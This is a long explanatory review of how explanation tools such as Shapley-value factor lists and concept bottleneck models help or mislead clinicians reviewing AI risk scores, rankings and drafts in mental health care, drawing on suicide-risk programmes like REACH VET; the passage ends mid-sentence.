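# Explanation tools for clinicians who review AI suggestions in mental health care

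## What clinicians are asked to review

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. In mental health care, it now includes programs that estimate a patient's risk of suicide, compare antidepressants, rate therapy sessions, and draft notes and messages. A *suggestion* is any output that an AI system offers a clinician for a decision. The clinician can usually follow it, change it or ignore it. Some systems also show an *explanation*, which is information meant to show why the system produced that suggestion.

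### One suggestion from start to finish

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a model calculates a patient's risk of attempting suicide when the patient checks in for an appointment. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* lists the model's inputs, which come from the electronic record: age, sex, race, diagnostic codes, medication, past use of health care, and a deprivation index for the patient's postal area. The score does not include anything the patient says at the appointment. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Its developers trained it on 3,250 manually validated suicide-attempt cases and 12,695 patients with no such history.

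Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of alerting clinicians in the hospital's neurology clinics. The model estimates the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and an estimate of 2% or more triggered an alert. This happened in 596 of 7,732 visits. In about half of these, chosen at random, a pop-up interrupted the clinician. In the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the pop-up opened only if the clinician hovered over them. Those words don't include a reason for the score. A system with explanations would add a line beside them naming, for example, a recent overdose and a new prescription.

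The clinician could then screen the patient or dismiss the alert, and could type a comment. The software stored the choice. Clinicians chose to screen in 42% of the visits with the pop-up and 4% of the visits with the side panel, although both used the same model and threshold. So how a suggestion appears on the screen can greatly affect what the clinician does with it, apart from whether it is right.

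An audit log (the stored record of what the system suggested, what it showed, and what the clinician did) may also record a click without showing what happened in the visit. In the pop-up group, clinicians recorded a decision to screen in 121 visits, but the notes documented an assessment in only 63 of them.

The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which across 561 patients would mean about 19 suicide attempts in 30 days, but the hospital's records showed none. The scores may have been too high for neurology patients, some attempts may have gone unrecorded, or the visits may have helped. A clinician with one patient and one score cannot tell whether the score was right.

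### Five kinds of output

The Vanderbilt alert is based on a *risk score*. A better-known example is REACH VET, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of suicide. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, describe a statistical model with about 60 predictors that runs every month on the records of almost 7 million patients. It flags the 0.1% with the highest scores, which was about 6,800 people a month in 2021. The programme then notifies each patient's provider and asks them to re-evaluate the patient's care, according to slides on the website of ISCTM, a society for clinical-trial methods. The agency has other tools of this type, including one that searches the clinical notes of veterans in PTSD care for signs of suicidal thinking (Government Executive, 2025).

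A *treatment ranking* puts the options for one patient in order. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (McCradden, Hui and Buchman, 2022) mentions a model that predicts a patient's risk of dropping out of antidepressant treatment. Comparing the predictions for several drugs produces a ranking. Clinicians thought the model could be very useful, but it covered only part of what they weigh when they prescribe.

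A *session rating* scores the therapist's work. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) concerns language models that judge fidelity, or how closely a session follows the therapy's method. The fidelity checklist has 60 items. A supervisor can use a transcript to rate the item on whether the therapist asked for feedback about the previous session, but needs the recording to rate the item on whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic.

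A *draft note or summary* is the most familiar of the five. In the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, the computer scientist Vivek Srikumar cites a program that takes notes during a session as a lighter use of AI that is already practical. Such a program might write "sleep improved, denies suicidal thoughts" for the therapist to correct and sign.

A *draft reply* is text for the clinician to send to a patient, such as an answer to a message about side effects. The nearest tested example is HAILEY, a system from outside the clinic that helps peer supporters write more empathic messages to people who seek help online. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2025) includes this system.

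### Auditing, modifying and approving

"Review" can mean several tasks. *Auditing* is finding out whether an output is right, in one case or across many. *Modifying* is changing the output. *Approving* is letting it take effect, for example by signing the note, sending the reply, or starting the drug.

Clinicians can easily approve or edit an AI suggestion without checking its accuracy. A therapist can sign a draft note without reading it, or spend five minutes improving its wording without asking whether the patient said what is in it. The Vanderbilt alert had no wording to edit, so clinicians chose between screening the patient and dismissing the alert.

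Auditing one case and auditing many cases also take different people. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* compared the model's flags with later deaths. About one in 2,000 flagged patients died by suicide, and 98.1% of the suicides were among patients the model had not flagged. A psychiatrist who sees a handful of flagged veterans a year could not discover either figure from those cases. Someone with access to the whole set of records could, but that person cannot tell whether the veteran in the psychiatrist's office is safe.

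Some laws require a person to review certain AI outputs, and some systems are designed to be contestable, meaning people can challenge an output and have the challenge take effect. Both depend on a reviewer who can audit outputs as well as approve them.

### Terms for judging an explanation

A clinic's software might score a patient as high risk and display an explanation next to the score, such as "two emergency visits since March."

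*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the output. The line about emergency visits is unfaithful if the score actually came from a prescription for sedatives.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. A psychiatrist may find the two emergency department visits persuasive because people in crisis often go there, regardless of how much the visits affected the calculation.

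*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. A doctor shows it if he interviews a patient, judges her safe, and then admits her to hospital only because the machine's score is high.

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The doctor acts on the score when it reflects an overdose nobody had told him about, and sets it aside when the recorded overdose turns out to be a coding error.

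*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) distinguishes between a model's accuracy, an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness, the user's understanding and the patient's benefit, and argues that each needs its own test. It also cautions that even a perfectly faithful explanation identifies what contributed to the model's output, which may not be what caused the patient's condition. For example, if emergency visits raised a patient's score, keeping her out of the emergency department would not necessarily make her safer.

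### Why checking is harder than in imaging

Much of the discussion of explanations in medicine concerns images, where a reviewer can often check the explanation by looking. McCradden and colleagues give the example of software that reports a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on a chest X-ray and highlights the area that supposedly led to the finding. If the highlight falls on the shoulder, a doctor spots the mistake at once. But if software predicts a high risk of suicide and lists "history of suicidality" as the reason, the doctor can confirm that the history exists but has no objective way to confirm that it matters to the patient's state today.

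Laboratory tests are little help because psychiatry lacks reliable biological markers for its disorders. Clinicians usually rely on a second opinion instead, but second opinions often differ. In the *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

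Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30% of patients, which is about the average across the trial's sites, they would agree on 58% of patients by chance alone (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). With a kappa of 0.28, they would agree on about 70%, but most of that agreement concerns patients whom both consider free of the disorder. When one clinician diagnoses depression, the other makes the same diagnosis only about half the time.

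Doctors often disagree on a psychiatric diagnosis even when they have the same information, so the disagreement can't be due only to patients telling them different things in interviews. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,038 doctors in 19 countries read written cases and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed roughly 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Doctors with long experience did not agree significantly more often than beginners.

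*Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies and found higher agreement, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.73 for the main groups of disorders, although results varied widely between studies. Study design may explain some of the gap. In many earlier trials, two clinicians rated the same videotaped interview, which makes agreement easier than when each conducts a separate interview. Clinicians in the field trials also had to make a diagnosis after a single meeting. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that the trials did not examine how reliability improves when the same clinician follows a patient over time.

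Even if the higher estimates of agreement between clinicians are right, a clinician who disagrees with a suggested diagnosis cannot conclude that the software is wrong, because a colleague might have made the same diagnosis. Clinicians cannot settle the question from published accuracy figures either. Ni and Jia list a tool that diagnosed mental disorders with 89% accuracy from 28 questions, but accuracy here has to mean agreement with some reference diagnosis, and in psychiatry these generally come from clinicians.

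Clinicians also have to review evidence that is mostly what people say. McCradden and colleagues imagine a patient who has agreed to let an app monitor his social media for signs of suicidality. After a bad day of news, he posts a link with a joke about jumping off the balcony, and the app alerts his psychiatrist. He tells her that he does not feel suicidal, but she starts the process for a compulsory evaluation. She can read the post that triggered the alert, but she cannot tell from it whether he was serious, so she has to weigh the post against his denial.

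Finally, clinicians learn late, if at all, whether a suggestion was right. The Vanderbilt score covers the next 30 days, and antidepressants usually need weeks to take effect. By then the clinician has acted, which may have changed the outcome. If she responds to a high score and the patient stays safe, the score may have been wrong or the care may have worked. Radiologists have this problem too, but they can often check with a biopsy or a second scan.

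### Where human review fits as automation increases

How much a clinician can check also depends on how much of the work the software does. *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (2026), by Zac Imel, Brent Kious, Vivek Srikumar and colleagues, divides automation into four categories. The last column of the table shows what each category implies for review.

| Category | What the AI does | When a person can review it |
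|---|---|---|
| A. Scripted systems | Selects from content that people wrote in advance | Before release, by checking the script |
| B. AI evaluates therapists | Rates or summarises sessions and gives feedback | During or after the session, by comparing the rating with what happened |
| C. AI assists therapists | Suggests interventions, prompts or phrasing | Before the patient hears it, often within seconds |
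| D. AI provides therapy | Generates its own replies to the patient | Through supervision, which may come after the reply |

Session ratings belong in category B and draft replies in category C. The framework also lists documentation as an opportunity for people and software to work together. It concerns the therapy conversation, so risk scores and drug rankings fall outside it, but they resemble category C in that the software's output goes to a clinician rather than directly to the patient.

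The risks differ by category. In category B, an unfair rating affects the therapist first, and the therapist has good reason to check it. In category C, a poor suggestion reaches the patient only if the therapist uses it, but the therapist has little time during a conversation to study the reasons for it. In category D, there may be nobody to read an explanation before the patient reads the reply. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In* says in a summary for teachers that the choice among categories should take account of clinical risk, the complexity of the judgement, and whether human backup is available. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* describes a similar range from assistive to fully autonomous systems, modelled on driver-assistance features in cars. Imel has a commercial interest in category B because he co-founded Lyssn,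 which develops AI quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services.

### What explanations are supposed to achieve

People who want explanations in these systems hope they will help clinicians catch more of the software's errors without rejecting its good advice. They also hope explanations will make responsibility clearer, so that after a death or a bad prescription, others can establish what the clinician knew and why she acted. Both hopes are reasonable, but researchers have to test them.

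Stan and colleagues say the most helpful way to study how explanations affect decisions would be to compare clinicians with and without the explanation while keeping the underlying prediction the same. Otherwise, researchers may credit the explanation with an effect of the prediction. They want researchers to measure errors caught, good advice accepted, bad advice rejected, time and workload, as well as ask clinicians what they thought.

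Responsibility is harder to measure. Accountability requires an identifiable person or body that must justify a decision, can be judged on it, and must correct errors. An explanation might help a clinician justify a decision. But McCradden and colleagues cite research in which clinicians tended to view explanations as a means of justifying their decisions, and a clinician could use one that way without having checked anything.

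## Explanations that list the factors behind a prediction

A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input a share of the credit. Clinicians usually see it as a short ranked list or a bar chart, such as "recent emergency visit +6, sedative prescription +3." *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that applied explainable AI to mental health, and 11 of them used feature attribution. Six of the 15 did not evaluate whether people could use the explanations.

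### Dividing the credit

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a common way to divide credit for a prediction among a model's inputs, uses a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its members when some of them achieve more together than apart. If the model received a patient's data one item at a time, each item would move the prediction by an amount that depends on which items came before it. An input's Shapley value is its average effect across every possible order.

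For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value φ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when i is added. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which those in S, and no others, come before i. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set.

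Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 2% when it knows neither of two facts about her. It gives 6% if it knows only that she recently visited an emergency department, 3% if it knows only that she has a sedative prescription, and 11% if it knows both. With two inputs there are two possible orders:

| Order | Points the visit adds | Points the prescription adds |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, then prescription | 6 − 2 = 4 | 11 − 6 = 5 |
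| Prescription, then visit | 11 − 3 = 8 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 6 | 3 |

The visit gets 6 points and the prescription gets 3, which add up to the 9-point rise from 2% to 11%. But the visit alone adds only 4 points and the prescription alone only 1. The other 4 points come from the combination, and Shapley's rule splits them equally between the two factors. A clinician who sees "+6, +3" cannot tell that part of the rise comes from the combination. A psychiatrist might care most about that part, because the combination could mean that a person in crisis has a supply of sedatives at home.

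Most real models have too many inputs for this calculation. With 61 inputs, there are more than two billion billion possible sets, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut that suits a particular type of model. Most models also cannot run with a blank input, so the software usually replaces inputs treated as "not known" with values from other patients, and the choice of those patients affects the result. Another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many small changes to the patient's data, records how the prediction responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

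### Errors a clinician can catch

A factor list is useful when it contains something a clinician can recognise as wrong. *REACH VET* (2018), a set of slides from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, lists the inputs to the original model in the REACH VET suicide-risk programme. They include arthritis, diabetes, lupus and prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol. According to the medical news outlet MDedge, a diagnosis of arthritis or diabetes adds to the score. These inputs may stand in for pain or poor general health, but a psychiatrist who found "statin prescription" at the top of a patient's list would have good reason to look again at the score.

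A list can also help a clinician notice when a prediction relies on outdated or irrelevant records. The model counts a prescription for the sleeping pill zolpidem at any time in the past 24 months, so a veteran who stopped taking it 20 months ago still counts as a user. It also counts emergency visits, whatever the reason for them. A clinician who knows a visit was for a broken wrist can discount it, but only if she knows it raised the score.

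This works only if the labels on the list are accurate. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, followed GGzE, a Dutch mental health organisation, as it built a model for hospital patients with severe mental illness. The developers wanted to include the quality of the therapeutic relationship, but the records had no such field. They instead used the number of main practitioners the patient had had during the stay, which they knew was a rough substitute but was the best they had. If a screen listed "poor therapeutic relationship" as a factor, a nurse might start asking what had gone wrong between the patient and her psychiatrist, when only the staff had changed. "Three main practitioners this admission" would be more useful because it describes what was actually recorded.

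### What the list leaves out

Factor lists are easy to misread as lists of causes. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* gives an example of wording for patients: "Your sleeping patterns accounted for 60% for this prediction." A patient could take this to mean that poor sleep caused 60% of her depression, when the figure describes only how much her sleeping patterns contributed to the prediction.

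Hummel and colleagues argue that, besides detecting a raised risk, clinicians must know which factors they can modify and which interventions are likely to help. Shapley values do not distinguish factors that can be modified from those that cannot. For example, the original REACH VET model's inputs include being male and having attempted suicide in the past 18 months, and no treatment can alter either. Even when a factor can be changed, its Shapley value does not predict the effect of changing it.

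Overlapping inputs cause a further problem. REACH VET's original model had separate inputs for an emergency visit in the past month and in the past two months, and for psychiatric discharge in the past one, six, 12 and 24 months, so a single event could count several times. Suppose the invented model also had two inputs for the emergency visit, which always agreed. The patient and her 11% risk are unchanged, but the two visit inputs now split the credit, getting about 2.7 points each, while the prescription gets 3.7 and moves to the top of the list. A clinician who reads only the first line would now ask about sedatives instead of the visit, because of how the developers chose to store dates.

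McCarthy says in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that VA reduced the model from 381 variables to 61, partly to deal with correlated measures. It used a penalised regression, which drops inputs that add little to the others. This makes the list shorter, but an input that remains may get the credit for several that VA dropped.

The list also can't include anything the record lacks. The clinicians who advised GGzE thought that recent events such as a relationship breakdown or intoxication mattered, but the organisation had no practical way to collect such information from patients every day. Even the standard suicide questionnaire, which the protocol required every year, had been completed recently in only 22% of cases. Clinicians suspected that staff often completed it only when they were already worried about a patient.

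The developers worked around some of these gaps by measuring the emotional tone of clinicians' daily notes, which was more negative for patients with suicide incidents, especially in the latest entries. This may well improve prediction. But if an alert lists "negative tone in recent notes" as a reason, clinicians are partly seeing their own worry again, and they could mistake it for independent confirmation.

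### How often a flag is wrong

None of these lists includes the proportion of flags that turn out to be right. If 500 of 100,000 patients (0.5%) will attempt suicide in the period that a model covers, a model with a sensitivity of 50% flags 250 of them. With a specificity of 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,500 patients, or 4,975. Of the 5,225 patients it flags in total, 250, or about 4.8%, are true cases.

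The software can produce an equally detailed list of factors for each of the 4,975 false alarms. Those factors will often be accurate. For example, the patient did go to the emergency department and does have a sedative prescription. A clinician can therefore confirm every item against the record and still not know whether this patient is one of the 250.

The proportion of correct flags falls when the outcome is rarer. The National Academies' *Identifying and Managing Veteran Suicide Risk* (2023) reports that, among veterans in the care of the Veterans Health Administration in 2020, the suicide rate was 55.5 per 100,000 for those with a mental health or substance use diagnosis and 29.8 for those without one. At the higher rate, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about roughly one flagged patient in 180.

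REACH VET flags far fewer people than this invented model. According to VA's slides, the people it flags are 15 times as likely to die by suicide within a year as patients overall. At the rates above, their risk is still less than 1%.

A flag with a 4.8% chance of being right can still be useful, because it identifies patients at almost ten times the usual risk. It would justify a phone call or a careful interview but not a compulsory admission, and a clinician needs the 4.8% figure to judge which response is proportionate. The simplest remedy is to show the number beside the factors, for example "of 100 patients with a flag like this, about 5 attempt suicide."

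### What clinicians see in practice

The Vanderbilt alert showed clinicians a warning without a reason. REACH VET is much more widely used, and public descriptions of its screen mostly cover the list of veterans and the follow-up tasks for staff. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report from the US federal audit office (GAO), describes a dashboard with a monthly list of veterans at each medical centre. At the seven centres GAO contacted, the June 2021 lists had 16 to 46 names each. A coordinator passes each name to a suitable clinician, and managers can check on the dashboard whether staff have reviewed the veteran's care and tried to make contact.

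GAO also published the model's 61 variables, but the list is the same for everyone and does not show which variables raised a particular veteran's score. Providers need that information because, according to MDedge, they tell patients how and why the system flagged their records. One official told GAO that the model had picked out newly diagnosed cancer patients because they spent so much time in hospital. A clinician who didn't know this might begin with a question about suicide that made no sense to the patient, instead of asking how he was coping with the diagnosis.

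Clinicians need a different kind of explanation when a model flags the same patient repeatedly. GAO found that 72% of flags between February 2017 and June 2021 were for veterans whom the model flagged more than once, and over 1,400 veterans were flagged more than 20 times. By the tenth month, the clinician already knows about the old overdose and the depression and wants to know what has changed since last month. Shapley values normally compare a patient with an average patient, so the same factors could top the list every time. Developers could compare the patient with their own record from the previous month instead.

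VA has since made the model more complex. McCarthy reports that it introduced REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, and *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a version that combines several models and uses 650 predictors. Government Executive still described the 61-variable version in July 2025, so even a clinician who had read about the programme might have had the wrong list of variables in mind.

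REACH VET limits the harm that an unexplained score can do, because clinicians are asked to re-evaluate the patient's care whether or not they agree with the score. A false alarm mainly leads to a review of the record and a conversation. An explanation matters more when the clinician has to decide whether to believe the prediction.

At GGzE, explanations became a requirement because clinicians asked for them. The developers first set out to prove that they could predict suicide incidents from the organisation's data, using records from 5,044 patients and a method that combines many weak models into a stronger one. When they presented the results, clinicians saw potential value in the model but said they needed to understand why a patient's risk was high in order to trust the model and plan treatment. They also feared that a decision based on a black box would be harder to justify than one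 based on an established protocol. The team's new aim was to give the reason for each alarm along with the alarm itself.

Hummel and colleagues gathered these views through the development team rather than directly from clinicians. The model was not in clinical use when they published, and the team had only planned the dashboard that would show the reasons. The case is good evidence that clinicians ask for explanations, but the team has not yet tested whether the explanations help.

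### Two explanations for one alert

Different methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction, even when none of them has made a mistake. In the invented example, one method might measure how much the emergency visit adds when the model has no other information, and give it 4 points. Another might measure how far the prediction drops when only the visit is missing, and give it 8. SHAP gives it 6. All three numbers are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a clinician would see only one of them and probably not know what it measured.

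Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about disagreements between explanation methods. The alerts came from a model that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, the researchers showed the top three factors according to two methods. In the first case, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other left it out. In the second case, both methods included it but ranked it differently.

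The clinicians were not very concerned. They said the important thing was whether the alert was accurate, and that they would assess the patient themselves anyway. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Another preferred one of the methods because it fitted the doctor's existing beliefs. That is a judgement of plausibility and does not show which method described the model more faithfully.

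The researchers chose cases in which the alert was correct, so the study can't show what the same clinicians would have done with a false alert and a convincing list of reasons. Disagreement is also easier to tolerate in intensive care, because a nurse can measure the patient's blood pressure, while a psychiatrist has no such test for suicide risk.

### Better testing or simpler models

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods cannot do what people want from them for decisions about individual patients. They describe ways that explanations fail and warn against requiring clinical AI to be explainable. They instead recommend thorough testing, on both the developers' own data and data from patients elsewhere, as a more direct way to reach the same goals.

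McCradden and colleagues apply this argument to psychiatry and conclude that a clinician can't know whether an explanation concerns this patient or the model's general behaviour. For Shapley values, this is a little too strong, because the software calculates them from the patient's own data and they differ from one patient to the next. But they also depend on the comparison patients and on the software's approximations, and the clinician usually sees neither. Even an exact calculation would only describe the model, so it could not show that admitting her was the right decision.

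The base-rate example supports Ghassemi and colleagues, because the 4.8% can only come from testing, not from details about one patient's factors. But testing gives results for groups. A model could perform well in three hospitals and still be wrong about a particular woman because someone entered another patient's overdose in her record. A clinician could spot that mistake in a factor list. This is a good reason to show one, as long as the clinician uses it to find errors and doesn't take a sensible list as proof that the score is right.

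Joyce and colleagues share the doubts about adding explanations to an opaque model, and they cite Ghassemi's paper, but they want to change the model itself. They ask for "understandable" AI, which they divide into transparency and interpretability. A model is transparent if its inputs and intermediate results correspond to how clinicians understand the same information. It is interpretable if people can follow how it turns inputs into outputs, if its internal weights have a clinical meaning, or at least if a user can change an input and see how the prediction changes. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, meets all three tests for interpretability.

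They think psychiatry needs this more than other fields because symptoms, diagnoses and causes are only loosely and probabilistically related. They recommend using complex models to discover which inputs matter, then building a simple model from those inputs alone. They acknowledge the objection that using the same data twice could make the simple model look better than it is, and answer that it should also be validated on new patients.

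A simpler model may be less accurate, but not always. GGzE's developers chose a complex model to avoid losing accuracy, and Hummel and colleagues consider it unresolved whether simplicity or accuracy should take priority. Joyce and colleagues mention an early project on computer diagnosis in psychiatry that compared decision trees with two statistical methods and found no clear difference in performance. Its developers therefore chose the trees, which were closer to how clinicians reason.

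A simple formula does not guarantee that a clinician will understand the prediction either. REACH VET's original model was a form of logistic regression, but its inputs included the number of days with outpatient care in the 23rd month before the assessment and the square of the number of days in psychiatric hospital in the seventh month. A psychiatrist could read the exact weight of each input and still not know what it meant for her patient.

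A Danish online clinic has tried a model that is closer to what Joyce and colleagues want. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine members of the clinic's screening team while they used the model, which suggests treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The model first combines patients' answers to each questionnaire into scores that psychologists already know how to read. It then estimates a probability for each treatment from those scores and some background information.

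The screen shows the psychologist the factors for and against a prediction side by side, along with how uncertain the prediction is. To estimate the uncertainty, the software runs the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 5% of the network switched off, and plots the spread of the results. A wide spread means that the prediction for this patient is uncertain.

The five psychologists said that the familiar scores, the factors for and against the prediction, and the display of uncertainty helped them trust the model. Their approval is encouraging, but the model was trained on treatment choices by psychologists at the same clinic, so it is not surprising that the factors it listed resembled their own reasons. The patients in the sessions were fictional, and none of the psychologists had used AI in routine practice. A test of whether such a screen helps clinicians reject bad advice has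 to include some, as an experiment on antidepressant choice did.

The psychologists would rely on the model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, but only with safeguards, such as a separate warning for suicide risk. They also asked for continuing data on how well it performed.

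## Explanations in terms of symptoms, and predictions clinicians can correct

When a model's input is an interview instead of a patient's record, its feature attributions are lists of words with scores. A clinician might see "always +4, people +3." The word "always" could come from "they're always watching me" or from "I've always liked school," and the list doesn't show which.

Models that use voice recordings or brain scans have a similar problem. The review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) calls for explanations that clinicians and patients can understand. Its example explanation cites slower speech, more first-person pronouns and unusual connectivity in a brain network. A psychiatrist can hear slow speech, but she is unlikely to count pronouns and cannot check the connectivity without a scan.

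A *concept-based explanation* explains a prediction in terms that clinicians already use, such as symptoms, instead of raw inputs. For example, if the explanation says that suspiciousness raised the prediction, a psychiatrist can ask the patient about it.

### From an interview to a list of symptoms

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, describe a system that predicts whether a young person is at clinical high risk of psychosis, an early phase that can come before a psychotic illness. It works on transcripts of a standard interview called PSYCHS, in four steps:

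1. The interview covers 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt, in a fixed order. Software compares what the interviewer said with the standard questions. Where the wording is at least 80% similar, it assigns that part of the conversation to the question's domain.
2. A language model rewrites each part as a paragraph in the third person, then revises the paragraph to add anything important it left out.
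3. A classifier labels each paragraph "high risk" or "healthy." The majority label becomes the prediction for the whole interview.
4. The software calculates Shapley values for the words in the paragraphs and combines them into explanations. These include a bar chart with one bar per symptom domain, the single most influential sentence, and a short narrative with a quotation from the patient, which a second language model writes.

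The transcripts (943 according to the main text, 944 according to the abstract) came from 581 people aged 12 to 30 at 24 international sites. All three versions of the classifier were more than 90% accurate on transcripts not used in training.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Because 83.6% of the transcripts came from high-risk patients, a program that called everyone high risk would be right that often, and the simplest version of the classifier, without the first two steps, did no better. The full system improved on this by recognizing more healthy people. One version of the classifier correctly identified 81% of them, up from 40%, while the share of high-risk patients it caught fell from 96% to 93%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from dividing the interview by symptom, which also made the explanations easier to understand.

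If only one in ten young people at a clinic were at high risk of psychosis, about a third of the positive predictions would be correct at the same rates. The proportion could be lower, because the study's comparison group was healthy, while clinic patients who are not at risk often have other problems.

Fong and colleagues asked 28 clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants, to rate seven ways of presenting the explanation from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

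| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred explanations based on symptoms to those based on words. The differences among the four highest-rated formats were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that adding a chart to the text helps.

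It also doesn't show that any format helps clinicians notice mistakes. In a ten-minute questionnaire, people reported what they found understandable. They did not have to decide whether a prediction was right, and the questionnaire's introduction described the system as over 90% accurate. An expert could give a narrative five out of five just because it reads like a good case summary.

In the published example, the narrative about guilt reports intense, unexplained guilt at least once a week, but the quotation beneath it is about regretting past choices and doesn't mention how often the guilt occurs. The interview may well contain that detail, but a clinician would have to find it in the transcript. When the developers used software to check the narratives against their source text, it classified 6.76% of the statements as contradicted by that text.

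CHiRPE's symptom bars are easy to misread too. A long bar for suspiciousness means the text about suspiciousness pushed the prediction towards high risk. It doesn't measure how suspicious the patient is, and the clinician can't change it to see a new prediction.

### Changing a symptom and seeing the result

A *concept bottleneck model* lets clinicians correct its predictions. The first part of the model turns the input into scores for a few named concepts, and the second part calculates the prediction from those scores alone. If a score is wrong, a clinician can replace it, and the second part recalculates the prediction.

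Suppose a model estimates the probability of depression from three symptoms, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present):

logit = −2 + 1.5 × sleep problems + 2 × anhedonia + 1 × fatigue

Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure. The logit is a running total that the model converts into a probability p with the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit)).

The patient told the interviewer he had been "up all night," and the software scored his sleep problems at 0.9. The clinician knew that he had been driving to his sister's wedding and normally slept well, so she changed the score to 0.1.

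| | Score | Adds to the total | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Sleep problems | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Anhedonia | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Fatigue | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total (logit) | | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| Probability | | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The correction lowers the probability from 0.79 to 0.54, which shows the clinician how much the prediction depended on a misunderstood remark. But the correction doesn't change the other scores. If the patient was tired only because of the drive, the fatigue score is also wrong, and the clinician has to notice that herself.

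*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of whether people use such controls well. In one, 363 members of the public judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model's concepts included "time pressure." In the other, 342 people distinguished between two species of sparrow, and the concepts included a striped chest. The model was right on eight of every ten items. Some participants saw only its answer, some also saw the concepts, and some could change them.

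People were more likely to change concepts the model had got wrong than ones it had got right. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. But about a third of the people who could make changes never did.

Making corrections helped only with identifying birds. Participants who used the controls identified 86% of the birds correctly, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer and 73% for people with no help. Those who used the controls may have been more motivated than those who ignored them. In the email study, being able to change the concepts did not improve accuracy.

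Bogani and colleagues suggest that correction works best when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to identify. Psychiatric diagnosis is difficult, but the concepts involved are often hard to identify. Deciding whether someone has lost interest in life takes more interpretation than checking whether a bird has stripes.

### Symptom scores from speech and text

Several recent systems produce the symptom scores that a correctable depression model would need. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instructs a language model to check an online post for the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. The model must mark each symptom "present," "absent" or "unclear," and copy the words that show a symptom is present. If the post doesn't mention sleep, the model must answer "unclear." An answer of "absent" would suggest to a reviewer that the writer had reported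 sleeping well.

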